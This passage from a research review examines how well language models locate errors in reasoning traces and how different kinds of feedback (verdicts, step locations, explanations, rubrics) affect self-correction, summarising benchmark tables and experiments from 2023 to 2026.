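The average score of OpenAI's o3 was more than double GPT-4's. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because its figures come from the whole-trace format, in which it did worst. GPT-4 almost matched o3 on object tracking when it wrote out a check of each step, which reasoning models do without being prompted.

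Training on long traces does not guarantee a good score. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on traces by DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4 on word sorting and logical deduction. The two Qwen3 models are the closest to a controlled comparison here, since they are the same size and only one writes long traces before answering. The Thinking version scored much higher on three tasks and about the same on the other two. But its lead on word sorting is suspiciously large. Always answering "no error" would have scored about 11% on that task, so missed errors alone can't explain the Instruct version's 2.8%. It may have reported errors in nearly every trace that had none, or given answers in the wrong format.

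The scores near 90% may be close to the highest the labels allow. On arithmetic, o3, gpt-oss-120b and QwQ-32B all scored between 90% and 91%, although they differed by up to 22 points on the bracket task. Some of these models may also have seen the dataset in training, since it has been public since 2023. Neither possibility is enough to explain a rise from 40% to 84%.

### Olympiad proofs

The competition proofs in Hard2Verify are much harder to check. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on them. They asked each general-purpose model either to name the first faulty step directly, or to give a verdict on every step, from which they took the first rejection. The F1 scores below are of the ProcessBench kind:

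| Verifier | Trained to reason at length | Names the first error | Judges every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 69.7% | 75.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| o3 | Yes | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 52.5% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 2.5% | 7.3% |

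Llama 3.3 averaged 58% on ProcessBench. On Hard2Verify, its balanced accuracy of 49.4% and F1 of 2.5% imply that it passed about 98% of the clean proofs and located about 1% of the errors. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 located about 12% of the errors. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers accepted more steps, and the weakest accepted almost all of them.

Reasoning models can also miss errors. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Human annotators rejected that step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open reasoning model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the error. GPT-5 was the best verifier by a clear margin, but its scores for identifying the first error imply that it was right on about 79% of either faulty or clean traces and only 63% of the other kind.

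Judging every step helped most of the stronger models and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points, but it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%. The best format still depends on the model, as it did in 2023.

### Longer thinking against more votes

Changing how long a single model thinks is a better test of whether long reasoning improves checking than comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. That comparison can't isolate the effect of long reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and training data. The gpt-oss models and GPT-5 have low, medium and high effort settings, and Pandit and colleagues measured how well the models judged individual steps at each setting. Going from low to high effort raised F1 from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 improved by about an eighth of its starting score.

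Pandit and colleagues then tried to get the same gain by repetition. They sampled 32 sets of verdicts from gpt-oss-20b at low effort and took majority votes among 4 to 16 of them at a time. The votes were hardly better than a single set. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so spending longer on each step helps and collecting more quick verdicts doesn't. Another reason is that a majority vote removes only occasional mistakes. If the model overlooks the same error in most of its attempts, the majority will overlook it too.

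### Models checking their own proofs

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote proofs and checked them, so Pandit and colleagues could see how each model judged its own work. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in the other models'. Pandit and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models have trouble correcting themselves. However, GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's wrong steps, so it is more likely that Gemini's errors are hard for verifiers in general to spot. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three verifiers to catch.

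For each proof, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model can meet this standard with very little ability to find errors. If it accepted every step, it would judge only the correct steps correctly, so the two shares would be equal. It only has to reject slightly more wrong steps than right ones for its share as a verifier to be higher.

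### Flags that turn out to be right

Researchers have tested newer models on harder material, but much of the evidence covers only half of the task. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra to find errors in traces from two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-6-Astra was given the question and the trace but not the reference answer. It flagged 3,197 errors and wrote a small repair for each one it classed as repairable.

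A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, then checked a random sample of 48 flags. It confirmed 42 (87.5%) as real errors and approved the repairs for 33 of those 42. Because the sample is small, the true rate of confirmed flags could be anywhere from about 75% to 94%. The two models may also make the same mistakes because they come from the same company, so a human audit would be more convincing.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would measure only precision, the share of flags that are right. If a set of traces contains 100 errors and a verifier flags 20 steps, 18 of which are wrong, its precision is 90%, but it has missed 82 errors. Nobody searched the traces for errors that GPT-6-Astra had overlooked. The researchers also gave it only traces with wrong answers, so the audit doesn't show how often it would flag correct steps in a sound trace. GPT-6-Astra didn't have to identify the first error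 in a trace and could also flag errors that followed from earlier ones. The study's accuracy figures imply about 715 failed attempts, with an average of four or five flags each.

This may be one reason the repairs helped so little. Li, Song and colleagues had the original models continue from just before a flagged step, with and without the repair. Over 2,478 flags, the repair raised the share of right answers from 5.9% to 9.7%. When a flag marked a later error, the models continued from text that still contained an earlier one. Many of the questions were also too hard for the models.

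Reports from researchers who use AI to check published papers need the same caution. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. One was in a calculation that Castillo-Ramirez had published in 2023 and had privately doubted for some time. This is a good record, but a tool whose flags were right only 70% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in six. The report also doesn't show how many mistakes remain in the papers that the AI passed. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a larger study of published AI papers, reports that experts confirmed 263 of 316 flags (83.2%), most of them minor, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed either.

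Measuring how many errors a model misses requires knowing about the errors beforehand. Alexis Akira Toda had helped to identify or correct an error in each of four published papers in economic theory, and asked several models to check those papers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes built counterexamples and corrected proofs. Four papers is a very small sample, and models have improved since the post appeared in June. Still, Toda's result is compatible with Castillo-Ramirez's, because a model can be right about nearly every error it reports and also miss most of the errors in a paper.

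Large-scale use hints indirectly that AI checking removes some errors. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many mathematicians now run drafts through a model before posting them. Gehrunger's chart sorts papers from an online archive by whether they contain a claim with a counterexample. The share without such a claim rose from 36% of 656 papers posted before August 2026 to 61% of 137 posted in August and September, and the share with a major problem fell from 6.0% to 1.5%. The 1.5% is only two papers, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the mathematicians and the later search for errors relied on similar models, errors that those models miss would not appear in either share.

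### Errors inserted in mid-trace

Researchers usually test whether a model catches errors as it writes by inserting one into an unfinished trace and letting the model continue. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models begin solving maths problems and stopped each one after 100 tokens (small pieces of text). Another model then altered a detail, such as a decimal place or an operator, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered version. In one problem, overtime pay was 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong rate, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself.

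Such corrections were much more common in reasoning models. The share of right answers for five of the seven models was:

| Model | Grade-school maths: unaltered | Grade-school maths: error inserted | Competition maths: unaltered | Competition maths: error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
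| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models can correct themselves too, which fits Tsui's finding that adding the word "Wait" once brings out much of this ability. Models trained to reason at length are still far ahead. DeepSeek-R1's lead may come partly from its size (671 billion parameters), but QwQ beat two ordinary models more than twice as large.

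Model size itself also matters a good deal. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school problems, some containing a false sum such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost far less. The test is closer to continuing someone else's work, since the models did not write the partial solutions. Some of the other alterations were not errors. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy when a solution correctly converted minutes to seconds partway through.

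Von Recum and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on nine open reasoning models. They took 600 competition problems that every model had solved, cut each model's trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and altered the text at the cut. The alterations included adding a wrong step, an invented fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. They then had the model continue each altered trace eight times, and counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models were robust on nearly every problem, and the strongest remained robust on over 99% even after five wrong steps in succession.

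Models write extra text to recover from a wrong step, but less than the paper's headline figure of more than 200%, which reflects the effect of irrelevant text such as the Wikipedia paragraphs. A wrong step lengthened QwQ-32B's traces by 16%, and a correct step written by another model lengthened them by 8%, so only about half of the increase was due to the error. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened traces by 3 to 18 percentage points more than a correct one. The exception, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either kind of step, so its extra length had little to do with the error.

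Models are much worse at recovering from a whole line of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct worked solutions, changed the final number by 1 or 10 wherever it appeared, and placed them at the start of a model's reasoning trace. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces got 28.5% of answers right, compared with 94.8% when the number was correct. Qwen3-8B got 37.0%, compared with 71.4%. These drops exaggerate the harm, because a model shown the correct version has practically been given the answer.

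Their second test, LaBoR, has a fairer baseline because it compares a model's accuracy after a bad opening with its accuracy on the question alone. The openings came from a small reasoning model, and Liao and colleagues kept only those that neither it nor a larger model had recovered from. Most of the eight models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. The test has only 53 questions, so a loss of 3.7 points is about two questions.

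### Noticing the error or solving the problem again

A model can recover from an inserted error without finding it, for example by ignoring the altered line and solving the problem again. Recovery rates include these cases as well as those where the model finds the error, so they measure how well a model locates errors less directly than the BIG-Bench Mistake scores do.

Some models do notice inserted errors. In one trace, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about two-digit numbers, and the model replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem's wording. But it also wrote "Wait" after a correct step by another model, then checked the step and accepted it. Expressions of doubt became more frequent after every kind of insertion, and were only slightly more common in traces that eventually succeeded. Such doubt seems to prompt a check more than it shows that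 the model has found an error.

The habit of expressing doubt does seem to matter, and it depends on style. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a trace without changing its content, sentences expressing doubt became about half as common as in normal traces, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration. Silver and colleagues saw a similar effect with QwQ, which recovered on 66.4% of grade-school problems when it had written the opening but on only 24.0% when another model had. However, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised robustness by less than one percentage point in von Recum and colleagues' logic tasks, where the models were already doing well.

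The strongest evidence that models recover by solving the problem again comes from an experiment in which Von Recum and colleagues altered traces 30% of the way through and then had another model continue them. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The smaller model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ's traces and on 65.3% when it continued its own. Which model wrote the start of the trace made almost no difference, so success depended on whether the model that continued it could solve the problem. Both models had solved all of these problems before.

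Reasoning models also recheck their work when nothing is wrong, so they can correct some mistakes without having noticed them first. In Liao and colleagues' test with altered solutions, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 tokens after a wrong opening and 7,900 after a correct one.

On the other hand, most models don't seem to start over. If a model discarded everything before a cut at the halfway point and solved the problem again at the same length, its trace would grow by about 50%. QwQ's grew by 16% on average over the five cuts, so it probably kept much of its earlier work, although a second solution can be shorter than the first.

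Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to catch. Silver and colleagues concede that the models would probably have rarely made the inserted errors themselves. The traces that GPT-6-Astra examined are better evidence about natural slips, because two reasoning models wrote them and had every opportunity to correct themselves. Li, Song and colleagues turned each flagged error into a short separate question and asked the model that had made the error four times. For 84% of the errors, the model answered correctly at least three times. So the model could usually do the step, but it had got it wrong in a long trace and still ended with a wrong answer. There were 2,700 such slips, though the models may have corrected some of them later and failed for other reasons.

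### Where the gap has closed

The best reasoning models can now find reasoning errors in the simple tasks used in 2023, contrary to the earlier claim that language models cannot. By 2026, o3 was at least 82% accurate on four of the tasks and 64% accurate on word sorting. In Tyen and colleagues' simulation, backtracking began to help on most tasks when error-finding accuracy reached 60% to 70%.

Models trained to reason at length are much better at finding errors in competition mathematics than ordinary models, which are close to useless at it, but GPT-5 still falls well short of matching the human labels. The results on Yeadon and colleagues' physics traces and on the agent runs in *AgentProcessBench* also leave much room for improvement. Models still need help finding their errors in the work that people would find hardest to check.

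## Choosing how much to tell the model about its error

Someone who knows that a model has made a mistake can choose how much to tell it. In the theatre-ticket problem, the model wrongly assumed that replacing a child ticket with an adult one would add £9 to the total. A message about this error could contain:

- nothing specific, only a request to check the work
- a verdict: the answer is wrong
- a location: Step 2 is the first error
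- an explanation: replacing a child ticket with an adult one adds only the difference in price
- the answer: there are six adult tickets.

Feedback is worth giving only if the model does better with it than by trying again without it. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because checking each answer can improve results even if the model never receives the verdict, by ending the attempts at the first right answer. Many experiments on feedback lack this comparison.

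### Asking for a check and nothing more

Huang and colleagues found that a bare request for review mostly lowered accuracy. Samanta and colleagues tried a more careful procedure called Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts):

1. The model writes one reasoning step at a time and ends each with a marker. The program then sends back the question and all the steps so far, and asks for the next one.
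2. When the model reaches an answer, a verifier judges whether it is right. If it passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the model rereads its numbered steps and names the first wrong one, or reports that it found none.
4. The program cuts the trace just before the named step, and the model continues from there.
5. The program returns to stage 2. It gives up if the model finds no faulty step or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

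The verifier in stage 2 can be an oracle or the model itself. Samanta and colleagues tested both versions on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of questions in maths, science and common sense.

When the models were their own verifiers, the loop turned 10.9% of right answers wrong and only 6.2% of wrong answers right. By the break-even formula for backtracking, this would help only a model that started with less than 36% accuracy. Samanta and colleagues then had the model check each answer nine times and tried different rules for combining the verdicts:

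| The loop continues if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers passed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check rejects the answer | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of the nine reject it | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine reject it | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

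Making the rule stricter or more lenient changed the numbers of repairs and losses together, so no rule was much better than a single check.

Looking at how each run ended did help. When the model eventually accepted one of its answers, the loop had changed 2.5% of right answers to wrong ones and fixed 6.4% of wrong answers. When the model rejected an answer but could not find a faulty step, the loop had changed 51.3% of right answers to wrong ones, and when it ran out of rounds, 77.4%. In both cases, the model had probably rejected a right first answer and then kept replacing it. The safeguard is to discard the revisions in these two cases and return the first answer.

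With the safeguard, Thought-ICS beat two earlier self-review methods on seven of the eight models. But those methods used ordinary traces, while Thought-ICS has the model write in separate steps, which raised accuracy even before any correction. Averaging the published results over all models and question sets gives an accuracy of 45.6% for ordinary traces, 52.2% for traces written in separate steps, 51.5% after self-correction, and 53.5% after self-correction with the safeguard. Self-correction with the safeguard therefore added only 1.3 percentage points to the accuracy of traces written in separate steps.

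The largest gains follow the same pattern. On one set of competition problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 24% with ordinary traces and 65% with separate steps. The loop lowered this to 46%, and the safeguard raised it to 67%. The jump from 24% to 65% may partly be an artefact, because Samanta and colleagues capped ordinary solutions at 2,048 tokens but allowed up to 100 separate steps.

### Telling the model that its answer is wrong

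The same loop did much better with an oracle as the verifier. These are the averages for the eight models on the five question sets for which Samanta and colleagues give full results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 40.6% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 48.3% |
| Ordinary trace, then correction with an oracle's verdict | 50.2% |
| Separate steps, before correction | 48.5% |
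| Separate steps, then correction with an oracle's verdict | 67.3% |

The oracle gave only a verdict, so the models had to locate the errors themselves. Samanta and colleagues estimate that this gave a clean prefix in 60% to 80% of cases with separate steps, and in 30% to 45% with ordinary traces. They had no human labels, so they compared each location with the steps chosen by three stronger models, but all three chose the same step only 51% of the time. The task also differed between formats. In an ordinary trace, the model had to quote the faulty passage exactly, and if the program could not find the quotation, the model had to start again.

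A clean prefix raised the success rate of each attempt by only about five percentage points. Most attempts failed with or without one, and the loop succeeded partly by trying many times. Problems that needed more than one round of correction took 8.5 rounds on average.

With that many attempts and an oracle to stop at the right answer, luck alone can raise accuracy a lot. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, went from 22% to 63% on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. Random guessing would find the right option within eight tries 90% of the time. The majority vote is not a fair control because it doesn't use the oracle. A better control would let the model start afresh each time and stop at the first right answer, but Samanta and colleagues do not report one.

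One of their examples shows how a lucky retry can look like a repair. In a table tennis tournament, everyone plays everyone else once. There are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers. The task is to find the total number of games. The model first answered 276, based on eight left-handers. It then identified Step 1 as the error, started over, tried three left-handers and got the correct answer, 36. But in the new trace, the model only checked that the number of wins was a whole number, which is also true with eight left-handers. Eight is impossible because they would have to win 161 games while playing in only 156, and neither trace includes this check.

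The model may not have been told that its answer was wrong. The published prompt for locating errors doesn't include this information, and it allows the model to reply that the reasoning is correct. The prompt for continuing contains only the question and the steps that were kept. The oracle may therefore have helped mainly by determining when to stop.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, include the missing control. They gave each model up to five attempts at a task, either independently or with its earlier attempts and some feedback in view. In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The results on two sets of programming tasks were:

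| Task set | Model | Independent attempts | Verdict only | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| MBPP Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
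| HumanEval Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| HumanEval Pro | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The verdict alone helped Sonnet a lot and Gemini somewhat, but made almost no difference to the other two models. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could identify why its code had failed without being told.

Telling models only that they had failed did not help on a set of tasks that required specialist knowledge. Each response had to meet a list of criteria, and the researchers measured the share of initially failed criteria that a model met in its best later attempt. Five models met 34.4% of these criteria after being told they had failed and 36.5% when they started afresh, a difference well within the margin of error. Being told that an answer is wrong helps a model that can guess what the problem is, but these tasks had too many possible problems.

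### Pointing to a step

PaLM 2 fixed about twice as many wrong answers when given the error's location from human labels as when given a random location. The model's own guess at the location is less reliable and can do harm. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected fewer of their errors when given their own guess at the faulty step, while DeepSeek corrected slightly more.

DeepSeek's success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% without the hint and 12% to 46% with it, so we can't tell whether the hint helped, harmed or did nothing. The drops for the other two models are too large to be explained by chance, but both models are old and weak by current standards.

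The guesses may have been wrong, but Li also suggests that they may have kept the model on its original line of reasoning. Thought-ICS also relies on the model's own guesses, but uses them to delete text. A guess that is too early removes only a few sound steps, whereas a wrong hint directs the model to look for an error where there is none. When the error's location is uncertain, cutting the trace is therefore probably better than adding a hint, although nobody has compared the two on the same traces.

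Li also let the models review and solve each problem again for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, and Li presents the repeated rounds as a way to compensate for poor error detection. But if each round were an independent try with the model's single-round success rate, three rounds would have corrected 61% and 64%, respectively. The extra rounds seem to have worked as extra attempts, with little sign that the models learned from one round to the next. Because all the initial solutions were wrong, the experiment also does not show how many right answers three rounds of review would have made wrong.

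If a model is correctly told where its error is, explaining the error may add little. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), a model that knew the right answers marked where failed attempts at financial problems went wrong and wrote a short critique of each. The model that had failed was then trained on the marked attempts, and the content of the critiques was largely unnecessary. But this result is about training, and an explanation may be more useful to a model that is revising an answer on the spot.

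### Explaining what is wrong

The early evidence for explanations comes from programming. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) first compared self-repair with fresh attempts. GPT-4 wrote programs, ran them against tests, explained any failures and tried again. Self-repair worked better with many initial programs than with many repairs of a few. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many tasks as it did with the same total number of fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many.

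They then replaced GPT-4's explanations with human ones. Sixteen programmers wrote 80 explanations for 40 failed programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each. The share of repairs that passed the tests was:

| Explanation by | Introductory tasks | Interview tasks | Competition tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Human programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

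Only 2 of the programmers' 80 explanations contained code, so they were mostly not giving away the solution. Their main advantage was accuracy, with 7 obviously wrong explanations compared with GPT-4's 32. They were also somewhat more likely to propose a different approach instead of a small change, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The explanations did not take especially long to write. Olausson and colleagues asked each participant for about an hour, or around 12 minutes per explanation, but did not record the actual times.

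Models newer than GPT-4 still gain from outside feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that on naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem with its response in 89% of cases when it saw the user's feedback and 70% when it did not. Feedback helped a small model more, raising its rate from 26% to 53%, but that was still below the large model's rate without feedback.

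Some of what passes for error feedback is really information about the task. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave models 1,000 problems, ranging from maths to law, and scored each response against a checklist with about ten items. The models then had four chances to revise. They received either no feedback, the whole checklist, or only the items that their last response had failed. The share of responses that met every item was:

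| Model | First response | After revising with no feedback | With the whole checklist | With the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

For both models, most of the improvement came from seeing the checklist, even though it did not say which items they had failed. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half of the items, the models fixed those and did poorly on the rest. The poor results may not reflect a failure to find errors, because a model cannot be expected to meet a requirement that nobody has told it about. Other models had drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may have revealed part of the answer.

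Yen and colleagues also found that critiques helped more when the critic had seen the grading rubric. On the specialist tasks, models met 36.8% of the criteria they had previously failed after a critique from a model that had not seen the rubric, no better than the 36.5% they met by starting afresh. When the critic had seen the rubric, they met 73.8%. For two of the five models, the informed critic also gave direct instructions instead of asking questions, which may explain some of their improvement. But the other three models, whose critics asked questions in both conditions, still gained 28 to 42 percentage points from the critic seeing the rubric.

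One case shows why the uninformed critics did so badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength coach for women when a user on a men's netball team asked for a training plan. It correctly refused and gave the user's team as the reason, but the rubric required it to give the user's gender. A critic who had not seen the rubric could not have discovered that requirement, however carefully they checked the response.

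The same caution applies to the large gains from test details in programming. The feedback showed up to two failed tests with their expected and actual outputs. Sonnet 4.6 failed 64% of the HumanEval Pro tasks in five independent attempts, then solved nearly all of them with this feedback. Because the model is strong and the programs are short, this suggests that some of the instructions were unclear. Yen and colleagues had already removed 15 of 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the instructions never named, and they acknowledge that other defects may remain.

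### When good feedback fails

Accurate feedback does not fix every error. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, the model received either only a statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation it had written itself with access to the solution, or a similar explanation by GPT-4.1 mini. A filter hid the final answer in the feedback.

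GPT-4.1 mini's explanations helped a good deal. With them, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of 30 competition problems, compared with 14 when it received only verdicts. But every model's accuracy levelled off, usually after two to four rounds, and stayed below what Jiang and colleagues estimated the model would reach if it used all the feedback.

They then had another model sort the remaining errors by cause. For Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, 63% to 100% of the errors on each set of questions came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback. By the tenth round, the errors that good feedback could easily fix were gone, so most of those left were ones where it had failed. The percentages therefore do not mean that the models ignored most feedback.

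Some of this failure came from repeating wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, a model could soon reach the right answer by eliminating each rejected option, but the models often repeated the same one or two wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues got better results by having the model write 25 answers, removing those it had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random. They found no link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the length of the problem. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so switching to another model may work better than explaining the problem again.

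Yen and colleagues saw the same repetition in code. Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed 48% of the time, which helps explain why telling it only that the attempt was wrong helped so little. They also used a model to rate 842 revisions across four sets of tasks. It rated 44% of them as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none.

A revision that addresses all the feedback can still fail by breaking something that was right before. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements. Over five attempts, it failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16; then 8, 11 and 16; then 4 and 16; then only 4; and finally only 11. It met each requirement at least once, but never all 18 in the same attempt.

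Stronger hints do not guarantee success either. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had a tutor model help a small reasoning model through competition problems, in order to produce training data. The tutor had a reference solution. When the model stalled, the program cut its trace back to the last useful step and added a hint at one of five levels:

- Level 0 names the next goal.
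- Level 1 adds the specific claim to prove.
- Level 2 gives a method for proving it.
- Level 3 outlines the whole argument.
- Level 4 carries out the one step where the model is stuck.

The hints became stronger each time the model failed to make progress and weaker when it succeeded. At first, the model often ignored them. It either ended its reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and went back to its own approach. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore rewrote the hints in the model's own style and added questions. For the first 200 tokens after each hint, they also blocked words like "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning.

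The model solved 768 of the 2,500 problems without help and another 1,362 with hints. It might have solved some of those 1,362 on a second attempt without hints, because it had tried each of them only once on its own. It never completed the other 370, even when the tutor did the difficult step for it.

A model may not accept even a complete solution. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) inserted the correct reasoning and answer into a model's own trace, as if the model had written them. The four models tested often went on writing at length, and sometimes wrote doubts about the solution or discarded it. Models newer than these, which date from early 2025, may behave differently, but the result suggests that it is risky to hide feedback in a trace and assume the model will follow it.

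### What to supply

Without outside information, it is usually better to keep the model's first answer. If the model has to review its work, a revised answer should replace the original only when it passes the model's own check, as in the Thought-ICS safeguard. When there is enough compute for several attempts, a majority vote over fresh answers is a simple alternative that does not depend on the model's ability to find errors.

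A reliable verdict, such as the result of a hidden test, should first be used to decide when to stop. Whether to show it to the model is a separate choice, which a small trial on the actual task can settle. Strong models may work out why their code failed. If a model resubmits the same answer, it should start again without seeing its failed attempt.

If a person has found the first faulty step, a sensible first move is to cut the trace just before it and let the model continue from there, provided the step has had no effects outside the text. If the person is unsure which of two steps is the first faulty one, cutting before the earlier one is safer. If several continuations fail, the model probably can't produce the right next step on its own, and someone needs to supply an explanation or the step itself.

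Explanations help most on hard tasks, where the whole approach may be wrong. The person writing one should admit any uncertainty and state any requirement the model could not have known. A rubric or failed test should go to the model or to the critic that advises it, since feedback from a critic without the rubric may help no more than a fresh attempt. Each revision needs a complete check, including the parts that passed before. Keeping the earlier attempts in full also helps. When Yen and colleagues replaced them with summaries, the success rate fell by 14.4 percentage points on a set of medical tasks but hardly changed on programming tasks.

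People who already have the answer rarely need the model to produce it again, except when they are teaching or making training data. In those cases, hints that start weak and grow stronger leave as much of the work as possible to the model. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that a known solution can also help a verifier find the error, especially if the solution is a corrected version of the faulty attempt.

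## What changes when the verifier knows the right answer

Knowing the right answer can mislead a verifier. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the area of a circle with a radius of 2, but uses the formula for the circumference by mistake. It gets 2π × 2 = 4π, which happens to be the right area. Because the answers match, the verifier may accept the solution without noticing the wrong formula.

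Knowing the right answer helps a verifier when a trace reaches a wrong one, because the mismatch shows that the trace contains an error. But the verifier can detect the mismatch by comparing the two answers, without reading the reasoning. If knowing the answer also helped it identify the faulty step, or catch errors in traces with right answers, that would be better evidence that it checks the reasoning. The results also depend on whether the verifier gets a full worked solution or only the final answer.

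### Comparing a trace with a worked solution

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 from PRM800K. Every solution contained an error, and the model had to give the number of the first faulty step. It received one of three things:

- the problem and the faulty solution only
- the reference solution as well
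- a corrected version of the faulty solution instead of the reference. The same model had written this version beforehand, using the reference and changing only what was wrong.

The share of first errors that five of the models located was:

| Model | Grade school: no solution | Grade school: reference | Grade school: corrected version | PRM800K: no solution | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
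|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
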